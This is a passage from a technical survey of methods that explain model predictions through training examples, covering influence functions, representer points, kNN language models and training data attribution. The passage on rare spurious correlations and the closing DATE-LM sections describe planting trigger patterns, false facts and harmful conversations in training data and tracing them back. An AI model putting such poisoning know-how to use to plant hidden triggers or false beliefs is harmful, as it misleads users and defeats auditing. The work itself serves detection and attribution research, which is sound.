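The comparison with influence functions is also inconclusive. The search for influential images covered only 1,000 training images, 2% of CIFAR-10, to save computation, so it probably missed most of the important ones. The comparison also used only 100 test images, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

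### Replacing the last layer

Another approach is to make the prediction depend on the neighbors. Su and colleagues did this in Wrapper Boxes by replacing a language model's final layer with a transparent classifier. Besides k-NN, they tried a decision tree, which compares coordinates of the embedding with thresholds until the input reaches a leaf, then takes a vote among that leaf's training examples. They also tried grouping the training examples into about as many clusters as classes and giving each input the majority label of the nearest cluster.

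The table shows the original accuracy of three models and the change in percentage points. The tasks were detecting toxic statements and natural language inference.

| Task | Model | Original | k-NN | Tree | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic statements | BART | 80.85 | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| Toxic statements | DeBERTa | 82.77 | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| Toxic statements | Flan-T5 | 81.38 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
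| Inference | BART | 90.28 | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| Inference | DeBERTa | 91.75 | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| Inference | Flan-T5 | 90.85 | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

With DeBERTa's embeddings, the tree was almost as accurate as the original model at classifying statements as toxic or benign, but the share of toxic statements it caught was 11.87 percentage points lower. Overall accuracy changed little because the tree also raised fewer false alarms on benign statements, which made up three-quarters of the total.

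The explanation is fully faithful only if it includes every example that voted. Including them all is easy for k-NN with a small k, but a leaf or cluster can contain thousands of examples. Showing only a few makes the explanation easier to read but leaves out most of the examples that voted.

Nearest neighbors don't explain the embedding itself. The network learned it from all the training examples, so an example that never appears among the neighbors may still have affected which examples do. Anyone using the nearest-neighbor classifier's neighbors to study one of the original network's errors should first check that the new classifier makes the same error.

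### Influence functions

Other methods leave the network as it is and estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. The best known are influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied to modern machine learning. The influence of training example z on test input t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

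Here ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes with each of the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula follows from four steps:

1. At the end of training, the average loss is at a minimum, so the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out.
2. Counting z slightly more, by an amount ε, adds a pull of −ε∇L(z).
3. The weights shift until the other examples pull back equally hard. H measures how quickly that resistance grows, so the shift is −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
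4. Multiplying the shift by ∇L(t) gives the change in the loss on t.

Removing z from n examples means ε = −1/n, so the loss on t changes by about −I(z, t)/n.

The same approximation correctly predicts whether removing each of the six animals raises or lowers the linear model's score for the cow on sand, but it underestimates the size of the changes. It predicts that removing the camel at (4,5) will lower the score by 0.12, but the score actually falls by 0.42. The estimates are too small because the approximation assumes a tiny change to the training set, and removing one of six animals is a large change.

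Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, a training example's influence on a test prediction depends on more than how similar the two inputs are. Examples also have more influence if the model fits them badly or if they differ from the rest in unusual ways. In a model that separated handwritten ones from sevens, some training sevens made a test seven harder to recognize.

They also compared two models that correctly classified the same picture of a fish. In a kernel model with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, nearby fish mostly helped, nearby dogs mostly hurt, and distant images had almost no influence. In a deep network where they trained only the last layer, both fish and dogs could help or hurt. Some of the most helpful training images were dogs that the network represented very differently from the fish, so a list of nearest neighbors would have left them out.

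Influence functions can also point to missing data, even though they rank only the examples that remain. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to the hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, and three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient, which suggested that the problem lay in the data on children. The model's coefficients did not make this obvious, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked children.

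### What influence functions estimate in deep networks

Computing the formula directly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p weights. With a million weights, p³ is 10¹⁸. Koh and Liang used approximations for which the number of operations grows only in proportion to np, but each error still needs its own calculation. A later section covers attempts to do this for language models.

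The formula also assumes that the weights are at the only minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a deep network. Koh and Liang checked the formula on a small network with 2,616 weights that had not fully converged. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual effects of removing an image had a correlation of 0.86. Basu and colleagues later tested other networks, found a poor match, and called the estimates "fragile".

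Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes:

- The formula describes a small adjustment to the trained network. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different minimum.
- To make H invertible, people usually add a constant to its diagonal. This acts as a penalty on moving away from the current weights.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also changes predictions because the network trains for longer.
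- The formula treats the effect of removal as linear.
- The software only approximates the product with H⁻¹.

The first three caused most of the mismatch, and for most networks the other two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead estimate fairly accurately how the trained network would change if it had to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions about the same. This may partly explain Koh and Liang's good result, because they retrained their network from its existing weights.

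Nearest neighbors are still useful for finding wrong labels or examples that a prediction relies on, but less useful for deciding which training examples to delete before training a new network.

Rare shortcuts are hard to delete from a trained network. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a few training images of one class. In datasets of 50,000 or more images, one to three altered images could be enough for a network to associate the pattern with the class. They then tried to remove the association with influence functions for groups of examples and with further training on the remaining data, but neither worked well. Penalizing large weights and adding noise to the inputs both reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. So even someone who knows which examples caused a shortcut may not be able to remove it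 without training a new network.

### Representer points

Yeh and colleagues introduced representer points in 2018 as a way to write a network's output as a sum over training examples, like the kernel sum in the first section. Suppose the last layer multiplies the embedding z(x) by weights w to get a class score, and training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖². At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

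(1/n) Σ Lᵢ′ z(xᵢ) + 2λw = 0

Here Lᵢ′ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with its score. Solving for w and multiplying by the embedding of a new input x gives

score(x) = Σ aᵢ z(xᵢ) · z(x), with aᵢ = −Lᵢ′ / (2λn)

Each term is one training example's contribution, which combines the example's similarity to the input with a coefficient that depends on how badly the model fits that example. The method takes little compute because it needs only the embeddings and one derivative per example and class.

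The sum is exact only if training included the penalty and the last layer reached a minimum. For most existing networks, someone must first refit that layer, and the result describes the refitted network. Each training example's coefficient is the same for every input, so an example the model fits badly can rank high for many unrelated predictions. The method also treats the embedding as fixed, so, like Wrapper Boxes, it misses any effect an example had on the earlier layers.

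### Similarity computed from the loss

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, measure similarity by changing the network's weights slightly and observing which examples the changes affect in the same way. Their kernel is the covariance of the losses on two inputs,

K(x, x′) = Cov[ℓ(x; w), ℓ(x′; w)]

where w varies randomly around the trained weights w\*. The method draws w with a probability proportional to exp(−βL(w)) times a Gaussian centered on w\*, so it favors weights that keep the training loss L low and stay close to the original network. If the changes that raise the loss on a cow on sand also raise it on camels on sand, the kernel rates these pictures as similar, even if their embeddings are far apart.

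The kernel is closely related to influence functions. A small change δ in the weights changes the loss on x by about ∇ℓ(x) · δ, so the covariance between the losses on x and x′ is about ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x′), where Σ is the covariance of the random weight changes. Near a minimum, Σ is approximately (βH + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian and γ sets how strongly the Gaussian keeps the weights near their starting values. Apart from sign and scale, this gives the influence formula with a constant added to the diagonal of H. Random sampling avoids the need to calculate with H⁻¹.

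To check the method, Adam and colleagues trained a small network on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. Covariances were close to zero between tasks and much larger within a task. They then applied the method to Inception-v1 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The kernel grouped the photographs into categories such as dogs, birds and vehicles. Some close pairs shared only a texture, such as a fluffy coat and fluffy animals, which might be a sign that the network uses a shortcut.

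Computing the ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 GPUs, and the results depend on settings such as γ. Adam and colleagues stress that the kernel shows only correlation. A high value means that two inputs are sensitive to the same weights, but training on one may not have caused the prediction for the other. The researchers did not test whether the kernel helps people correct errors.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

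An accurate ranking of training examples is useful only if people can interpret it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) used influence functions to detect a text classifier's shortcuts, but the researchers knew which ones to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find shortcuts they don't already know about.

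They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a network a shortcut model if adding the feature to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time. For normal models, the rate was below 10%.

They compared three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for user-chosen concepts, and rankings of training images by influence. To reduce computation, they calculated influence on a linear model trained to imitate the network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. For 150 test images, the influence rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with those from representer points, so the choice between these two methods may matter little here.

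When a test image contained the shortcut, a shortcut model's top-ranked training images contained it more often. For test images without it, Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference between the rankings of shortcut models and normal models. They compared only the share of top-ranked images that belonged to the test image's class. Two rankings can have the same share and contain completely different images, so a person might notice differences that this measure misses. The measure could also be misleading, because a shortcut increased the share, which made the ranking look more sensible.

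They therefore also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Display | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
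|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the shortcut model only when they saw concept scores and knew about possible shortcuts. With influential training images, the median was 3 in every case. The images seem to have made participants who had not been told about shortcuts more cautious about both models, without helping them tell the two apart.

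This is compatible with the study by Suresh and colleagues, in which physicians who saw a heartbeat's neighbors agreed with fewer wrong predictions. The physicians judged individual predictions in their own field, while these participants judged a whole model. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the critical step is choosing a test image that contains the shortcut. Someone investigating an error often already has such an image. If a network misclassified an X-ray because of a hospital tag, for example, that X-ray contains the tag. But the misclassified image does not help when the shortcut's absence caused the error, as when a network misses a cow because there is no pasture.

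Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied later that year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicted from a single explanation whether the explained model was a shortcut model. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 140 of these models and tested it on explanations from the other 60.

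With influential training examples, the classifier was right 68% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still scored 62% to 86% on images from other classes that did not contain the shortcut. With heatmaps, its overall accuracy ranged from 72% to nearly 100%.

So explanations do contain information about shortcuts, though people may not be able to see it. But the classifier learned from 70 labeled models with the same shortcut and 70 without it. Someone who has one network and does not suspect a shortcut has no such examples, so the result does not show how to find an unknown shortcut in practice.

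### What k-NN provides by construction

With k-NN, we know exactly which examples produced a prediction, and we can find the exact effect of deleting or relabeling one by recounting the votes. For a deep network, we can replace or refit the last layer so that the prediction is also an exact sum of contributions from training examples, or we can estimate an example's effect on the unmodified network.

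Su and colleagues tested how useful exact recounting is by looking for training examples whose removal would change a given prediction. For k-NN, they removed the closest examples with the predicted label until the prediction changed, then looked for a smaller set that would still change it. This worked for every test input. They compared this with an earlier method that uses influence functions to choose which examples to remove from a logistic regression's training data. The earlier method worked for 27% of the toxic-speech inputs and 0.4% of the inference inputs. It probably failed on inference because it was designed for tasks with two classes, and inference has three.

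However, the median number of examples that had to be removed to change a prediction was 211 for toxic speech and 77.5 for inference. When we remove a neighbor, the next closest example replaces it and often has the same label. So even in k-NN, the few neighbors used to make a prediction are not the same as the set of examples whose removal would change it.

These recounts also keep the embedding fixed, even though the network learned it partly from the removed examples. Retraining without them could change the distances, and the prediction might not change as expected. So when k-NN uses a learned embedding, as with a deep network, the only sure way to find out what a change to the data would do is to make the change and retrain, preferably several times, with control runs on the unchanged data.

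## Nearest-neighbor language models: finding a case and using it

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. A nearest-neighbor language model also looks up similar passages in a datastore and counts which words followed them. The network that embeds the passages stays fixed, so people can add or delete passages without retraining it.

### The kNN-LM

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced this design and called it the kNN-LM. It works in four steps:

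1. Run a trained language model over a collection of text. For every word, store the word together with the embedding of the text before it. These pairs form the datastore.
2. To predict the next word of a new text, embed the text so far and find the k stored contexts closest to it.
3. Take a weighted vote, as in k-NN classification. Each neighbor votes for the word that followed it, with weight exp(−dᵢ), where dᵢ is its squared distance. A word's share of the total weight is its probability, p_kNN.
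4. Mix this probability with the language model's own, using a fixed weight λ.

In symbols, the mixed probability of a word y is

p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a passage about a New Zealand rugby team breaks off after "Having made a significant impact on the". The language model gave the next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. The datastore contained a sentence from another article, about the team's captain, with the phrase "had a lasting impact on the development". This neighbor got nearly all the weight, so p_kNN was 0.998. With λ = 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.34.

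Researchers usually score language models by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 16 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, with k = 1,024 and a datastore of 103 million entries, all from text the network had already trained on. In another experiment, a network trained on 100 million words and given a datastore of 3 billion words reached 13.73, while a network trained on all 3 billion words reached 15.17.

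### Two ways to fail

When a kNN-LM predicts the wrong word, we can check whether the right word was in the list of neighbors. If it was not, p_kNN is zero for that word, and the mixture gives it a lower probability than the language model alone would. In the rugby example, the probability of "development" would have dropped from 0.124 to 0.093. This is a retrieval failure, a term that *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses both when the store lacks the needed case and when the search ranks it too low. These correspond to a missing case and a bad similarity measure.

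If the right word was on the list but the model predicted another, the model failed to use what it had retrieved. This can happen even when every neighbor has the right word. Suppose the language model gives a wrong word a probability of 0.60 and the right word 0.10. With λ = 0.25, the right word gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.325, and the wrong word gets 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. Even when all the neighbors have the right word, they can correct the prediction only if the language model's probability for the wrong word exceeds its probability for the right word by less than λ/(1 − λ), which here is one third.

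Both failures affect rare words. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) averaged results over all the words in Wikipedia articles chosen for their rare phrases, using GPT-2 XL, which had not trained on Wikipedia. The datastore lowered overall perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68. But for words that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, p_kNN was on average lower than the language model's own probability, so mixing it in made the prediction worse. Khandelwal and colleagues had believed that the datastore helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts, but they had looked at examples in which the neighbors did much better than the language model.

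They also measured the hit rate, which is how often the right word appeared among the neighbors. With 1,024 neighbors, it was close to 100% for the most common words and below 50% for words with fewer than ten entries. The table gives their averages for four words. The last column shows the average p_kNN when the search finds the word, which is the overall average divided by the hit rate, because p_kNN is zero when the search misses.

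| Word | Entries in datastore | Language model | p_kNN | Hit rate | p_kNN when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.518 | 0.137 | 60% | 0.23 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 52% | 0.06 |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.309 | 0.016 | 57% | 0.03 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 99% | 0.53 |

For "FreeBSD", a search that never missed would only raise p_kNN from 0.03 to about 0.06, if the weights stayed the same. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the small weight of the right entries, and at most six of the 1,024 neighbors can be right. With a larger k, the search finds the word more often but also returns more neighbors with other words.

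Nishida and colleagues found several reasons why the search has trouble with rare words. The stored contexts of rare words are more scattered, and the entry closest to such a context usually belongs to a different word. The compression that makes a large datastore searchable also distorts rare words' embeddings more, though the size of this distortion was only weakly related to how much the datastore helped or hurt.

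### Better perplexity, few better answers

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether lower perplexity leads to better answers. They added datastores to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One datastore, "Wiki", combined Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and the other contained mathematics textbooks. Each datastore lowered perplexity on text like its own and raised it on the other kind. For Llama 2, the Wiki datastore lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74 but raised it on mathematics from 7.90 to 8.75.

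Nine of the tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, could mostly be solved by matching patterns. Gains on these tasks were small and inconsistent, and the Wiki datastore raised accuracy in only about half of the model-task pairs. At least one gain was a coincidence, in which the mathematics datastore corrected Llama 2's classification of a positive sentence because irrelevant textbook passages happened to continue with positive words.

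On eleven tasks that required reasoning or combining facts, the Wiki datastore lowered the score in 27 of 33 model-task pairings. Most of the losses were small, but Llama 2's score fell from 41.81% to 38.31% on difficult science questions and from 14.83% to 12.05% on grade-school mathematics.

The neighbors help to explain some of these errors:

- Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the language model alone correctly answered Tesco. The closest stored context ended in "Supermarket giant", followed by "Asda", and the kNN-LM answered Asda. Tesco was also among the top neighbors, so this was a failure of use.
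- Another question asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. The top neighbors came from passages about *Stargate* alone, and the kNN-LM named an actor from that series who did not fit the second condition. The datastore contained both facts, but in separate paragraphs, and each neighbor contributes only the word that followed one passage.
- When the question was how many instruments there are among three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, the search found contexts that were followed by numbers. Two of the top three were about scheduling tasks. The kNN-LM answered 10 instead of 11.

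In the last example, the datastore would help only if it contained the same sum, because the method can copy a stored word but can't count.

A poor choice of λ could also cause losses, so Geng and colleagues searched for the λ that gave the correct answers the highest probability on a few labeled examples from two of the tasks. The best value was close to 0, which amounts to ignoring the datastore.

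### When the answer is always among the neighbors

Geng and colleagues separated retrieval from use by building datastores from the benchmarks' own training and test examples, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbors. The table compares these results with those from Llama 3 alone and those from the ordinary Wiki datastore. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into a search engine, HotpotQA requires combining facts from several passages, and OpenbookQA is multiple choice. When a model writes its own answer, the score measures its word overlap with the correct one.

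| Benchmark | Llama 3 alone | Wiki datastore | Answer always among the neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.64 | 24.00 | 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 25.14 | 24.48 | 49.85 |
| OpenbookQA | 55.80 | 53.80 | 95.60 |

Much of the original problem was retrieval, because scores on the first two benchmarks roughly doubled once the search was guaranteed to find the right case. But the scores were still below 50, and the remaining errors came from failing to use the retrieved case. Perplexity did not reflect these errors. It fell to similar levels on Natural Questions (from 112.56 to 8.91) and OpenbookQA (from 255.76 to 9.41), although the score on one was twice the score on the other.

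The format of the task probably explains much of this difference. In a multiple-choice question, the datastore only has to raise one option above a few others. When the model writes an answer, it has to choose each word from its whole vocabulary, and a wrong first word changes the context for every later search. Geng and colleagues used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, with every neighbor supporting the right word, a wrong word would still have ranked higher if the language model had given it a probability more than 0.43 above that of the right word.

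These results show the limits of this way of using stored text, not of current language models. Current models are far more capable than the three in the study, and they usually take retrieved text as input instead of mixing next-word votes from stored examples into their predictions.

### Half the gain without a datastore

Khandelwal and colleagues found evidence that forgetting alone does not explain why a datastore improves a language model's predictions. They trained a second network until it predicted every word of the training text perfectly. Mixing its predictions with the original model's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.

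In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) looked for other explanations. The kNN-LM takes its embeddings from just before the network's last block of computation, so it uses a different representation of the context than the network's output layer does. To test whether this difference matters, they trained a new output layer on the same embeddings and mixed its predictions with the original ones, without any datastore.

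| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.75 |
| With the new output layer | 20.35 |
| With the datastore | 19.17 |

The new layer recovered about 55% of the gain. It had one vector for each of 33,000 words and word pieces, while the datastore had about 5,000 times as many vectors and took up 300 gigabytes. By itself, the new layer was worse than the original model, with a perplexity of 22.58. The improvement came from averaging its predictions with those of the original model, which had somewhat different errors.

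So an improvement from k-NN does not show that the base model lacked memory. The stored cases may still account for some of the other 45%, because perplexity kept falling as Xu and colleagues enlarged the datastore, whereas giving the new layer several vectors per word helped little.

Xu and colleagues also found that the model predicted worse when it used the true nearest neighbors. Large datastores need an approximate search, which misses some neighbors and miscalculates some distances, but replacing it with an exact search raised perplexity from 19.17 to 19.74. They suspect that the approximation prevents overfitting to the training text. Tuning how sharply the weights fall with distance reduced the difference but did not reverse it. Better predictions are therefore weak evidence that the search found the most relevant cases.

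### Irrelevant detail in the training text

Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, ruled out another explanation, that the output layer is too small to express the kNN-LM's predictions. For each context, they searched for an input vector that would make the existing output layer reproduce the kNN-LM's probabilities. The vectors they found gave a perplexity of 16.76, compared with 16.92 for the kNN-LM and 20.13 for the language model alone. The output layer could therefore have made the better predictions, but the earlier layers did not give it the right input.

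They then tested whether language models have trouble with facts that always appear alongside irrelevant detail. They invented 500 villagers with one to five children each and trained GPT-2 XL on sentences such as "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery". The test sentences left out the detail, as in "Sal Gougis is the parent of Montgomery". A perfect model would divide its probability equally among a villager's children. The table gives the average logarithm of the probability of the right name, where higher is better.

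| Training steps | GPT-2 XL | With k-NN | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −3.91 | −2.67 | −0.96 |
| 4,000 | −2.78 | −2.47 | −0.96 |
| 16,000 | −3.50 | −3.17 | −0.96 |

The datastore closed 42% of the gap to a perfect model after 2,000 training steps, but only 13% after 16,000. Training beyond 4,000 steps made the language model itself worse on the short sentences.

Chiang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next word from the stored embeddings and used it instead of the search. On the villagers, this lowered perplexity from 19.66 to 10.76, while k-NN lowered it only to 17.69. The small network used the same embeddings and training sentences as k-NN, including the irrelevant details. The embedding of "Sal Gougis is the parent of" must therefore have contained information about the child that the language model's last layers did not use. The network that recognized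 blond hair had a similar fault, since retraining only its final layer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Nearest neighbors did not use much of this information either, probably because the detail about Chichester shifts the stored embedding, just as sand shifted the cow away from other cows. The distance includes that shift even though it is irrelevant to the child. So irrelevant neighbors don't prove that the embedding lacks the needed fact. Training another small network on the embedding is a better test.

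This experiment used artificial sentences. On ordinary Wikipedia text the ranking was reversed, with a perplexity of 16.92 for k-NN and 18.68 for the small network. Chiang and colleagues say they don't know why k-NN handles irrelevant detail better than the language model does. They also found the problem in Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo and concluded that it may be a fundamental limitation of how language models are trained, but results from two models that are now several generations old aren't enough to establish that.

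### Networks that imitate the search

More recent work has mostly replaced the datastore with a network trained to predict what the search would return. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared such a network with a kNN-LM built from the same Wikipedia text. On five question-answering benchmarks, the datastore raised Mistral 7B's average score from 32.12 to 32.57, and the network raised it to 36.06. But the comparison favored the network, because the researchers tuned its λ for each task and fixed the datastore's at 0.1.

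Wei, Cao and colleagues extended the approach to a datastore of 207 billion entries in *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026). In a control that addresses the point made by Xu and colleagues, they replaced the imitation in the mixture with an ordinary language model of the same size, trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the ordinary model provided 57% of the imitation's gain on legal tasks and 43% on biology tasks. About half of the benefit therefore again came from adding a second predictor, and the rest came from learning from neighbors.

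A network trained to imitate the search doesn't produce a list of neighbors. Running the search afterwards could reconstruct the list, but the network's top word matched the search's in only 87% of 1,024 samples, even though these came from the network's training data. In the other 13%, the neighbors would support a different word from the one the network ranked first.

An average score also doesn't show how many correct answers a memory turns wrong. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) counted corrected and broken answers separately, using Mistral 7B and 38,627 questions. A network trained to imitate k-NN corrected 633 wrong answers and broke 482 right ones, for a net gain of 0.39 percentage points.

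They trace part of the damage to overconfident neighbors. In their k-NN training data, a single word had at least 95% of the probability at 87% of positions, compared with 22% of positions for the language model. A network that learns to be this certain can override a correct answer. Their alternative, ResMem, learns from the predictions the language model makes after reading relevant passages, and it learns only the correction the model needs. It corrected 704 wrong answers but made 381 correct answers wrong.

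### When the model reads what it finds

Most current systems put the passages they retrieve into the model's input, so the model can combine facts from several of them. Researchers can detect retrieval failures as easily as before, by checking whether the passages contain the answer. It is harder to explain why a model misuses the passages it receives, because its output is no longer a vote among retrieved examples that researchers can recompute. They can still repeat Geng and colleagues' test by giving the model the right evidence.

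*MemTrace* (2026) applied this distinction to 300 difficult questions about information in a system's long-term memory. The system solved 59 of them. A simple search missed the evidence for 21 of the others and found it for the remaining 220, which the system still did not solve. For these questions, improving the search alone would have fixed few of the errors.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 wrong answers that models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters gave after receiving a passage containing the correct answer. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of these errors were responses with no meaningful overlap with the passage. The 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer in another 24% of its failures. Automatic rules sorted the errors and matched human reviewers' judgments on 89% of a small sample.

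Larger systems that search the web can fail in a different way, by finding a relevant page and not opening it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often answered from the short preview in the search results instead, and that those answers were more likely to be out of date. Giving the models the evidence directly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In some of the remaining cases, as with the villagers, the network had represented the right information but did not use it. The retrieved answer ranked above the outdated one in the network's upper layers but below it in the final layers.

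## Searching the training data of large language models

A language model that answers without retrieving anything has no list of passages to inspect. If it states that the Italian confectioner Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, the closest equivalent to checking its neighbors is to search the text it learned from. This is a form of training data attribution, which covers any method that scores how much each training example contributed to an output. The search has four steps:

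1. Convert the output and every candidate passage into a form that allows comparison.
2. Search an index of the training text for likely candidates.
3. Rank the candidates by a score.
4. Remove the highest-ranked passages, retrain the model and check whether the output changes.

Retraining costs so much that researchers often skip the last step. The most common scores are:

- **Word matching.** BM25, a standard search formula, counts the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight.
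- **Embedding similarity.** This is a nearest-neighbor search, using either the model's own hidden states or the embeddings of a separate model.
- **Gradient similarity.** Two texts z and t score high if their loss gradients point in nearly the same direction, so that training on one would move the weights in nearly the same way as training on the other:

score(z, t) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(t) / (‖∇L(z)‖ ‖∇L(t)‖)

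Influence functions also use gradients but correct them for the curvature of the loss.

### Planted errors that word matching misses

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores on three tasks: selecting useful training data, finding harmful examples and tracing facts. On data selection, the choice of score hardly mattered. A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 49.83% on seven tests after training on randomly chosen text and 50.26% with text chosen by gradient similarity, which took 11 times as much computation. It averaged 50.63% with text chosen by a simple classifier that rates how educational a text is.

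The fact-tracing experiments began with an existing test of 285 facts, each with ten supporting sentences among 6,708 training examples. Word matching was by far the best method for finding these sentences. But the sentences mostly restated the fact in similar words, so any method that could detect shared wording would score well.

Jiao and colleagues therefore built a second test. They chose 20 answers and replaced each one with a wrong answer in half of the training examples that contained it. One altered example gave Canada as the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese. After training, the model also gave wrong answers to some questions it had not seen, such as where Pietro Ferrero died. The task was to trace these answers back to the altered examples. Apart from the word "Canada", the question about Ferrero has little in common with the sentence about cheese, in either wording or topic.

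The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Recall is the share of relevant examples that a method ranked in its top 50. The other columns show how often the model still gave the original answer after retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples. Lower figures there suggest that the removed examples mattered more. LESS is a version of gradient similarity that takes the training algorithm into account.

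| Score | Recall, true facts | Correct answers after removal | Recall, planted errors | Wrong answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.866 | 39.3% | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.370 | 40.0% | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Gradient similarity | 0.257 | not reported | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.036 | 29.3% | 0.491 | 23.0% |

Word matching clearly lost its advantage on the planted errors. Hidden-state similarity lost only its lead over gradient similarity, and the two were practically tied. In a trained model, the hidden state reflects the answer the model is about to give, which may be why hidden-state similarity could still connect Ferrero with the cheese. Both recall scores are better than they look, because each wrong answer appeared in roughly 62 training examples and the top 50 could contain at most about 80% of them.

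### Rankings that don't predict effects

The removal columns show a different pattern from the recall columns. Hidden-state similarity and gradient similarity found almost the same share of the altered examples, but removing the examples that gradient similarity ranked highest eliminated nearly all the wrong answers, while removing those that hidden-state similarity ranked highest left a fifth of them. On the true facts, LESS found almost none of the supporting sentences, yet removing the examples it chose reduced correct answers more than removing those found by word matching. As with the linear model of cows and camels, an output does not always depend on the examples that resemble it.

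The size of these effects is uncertain because Jiao and colleagues report no control with randomly removed examples. They tested only questions the model had answered wrongly in all five attempts, and some of those answers would probably have changed after any retraining. Gradient similarity's advantage over hidden-state similarity does not depend on such a control. It also appeared in a smaller Llama model, where the rates were 10.2% and 28.3%, but the rates were nearly equal in a third model.

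In a search for harmful examples, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 harmful conversations into 10,000 harmless ones. With the 8-billion-parameter model, hidden-state similarity ranked the harmful ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.989 out of 1. When they added about 100 conversations in which the assistant refused a harmful request, the score fell to 0.585. Hidden-state similarity had largely picked out conversations about harmful subjects, whether or not the assistant's answer was harmful. The score for Wildguard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

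They also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model without the added refusals. In one of the three datasets, the model originally complied fully with 60.0% of harmful requests. That rate rose to 74.0% when the examples were ranked by hidden-state similarity and fell to 55.3% when they were ranked by LESS, although the LESS ranking was less accurate. Much of this difference may be chance. In another dataset, the model complied with 22.7% of requests after the removal based on LESS, when at least 67 of the 97 harmful examples remained, but with 32.0% when it had trained on no harmful examples. Leaving in most of the harmful examples is unlikely to make a model safer than removing all of them.

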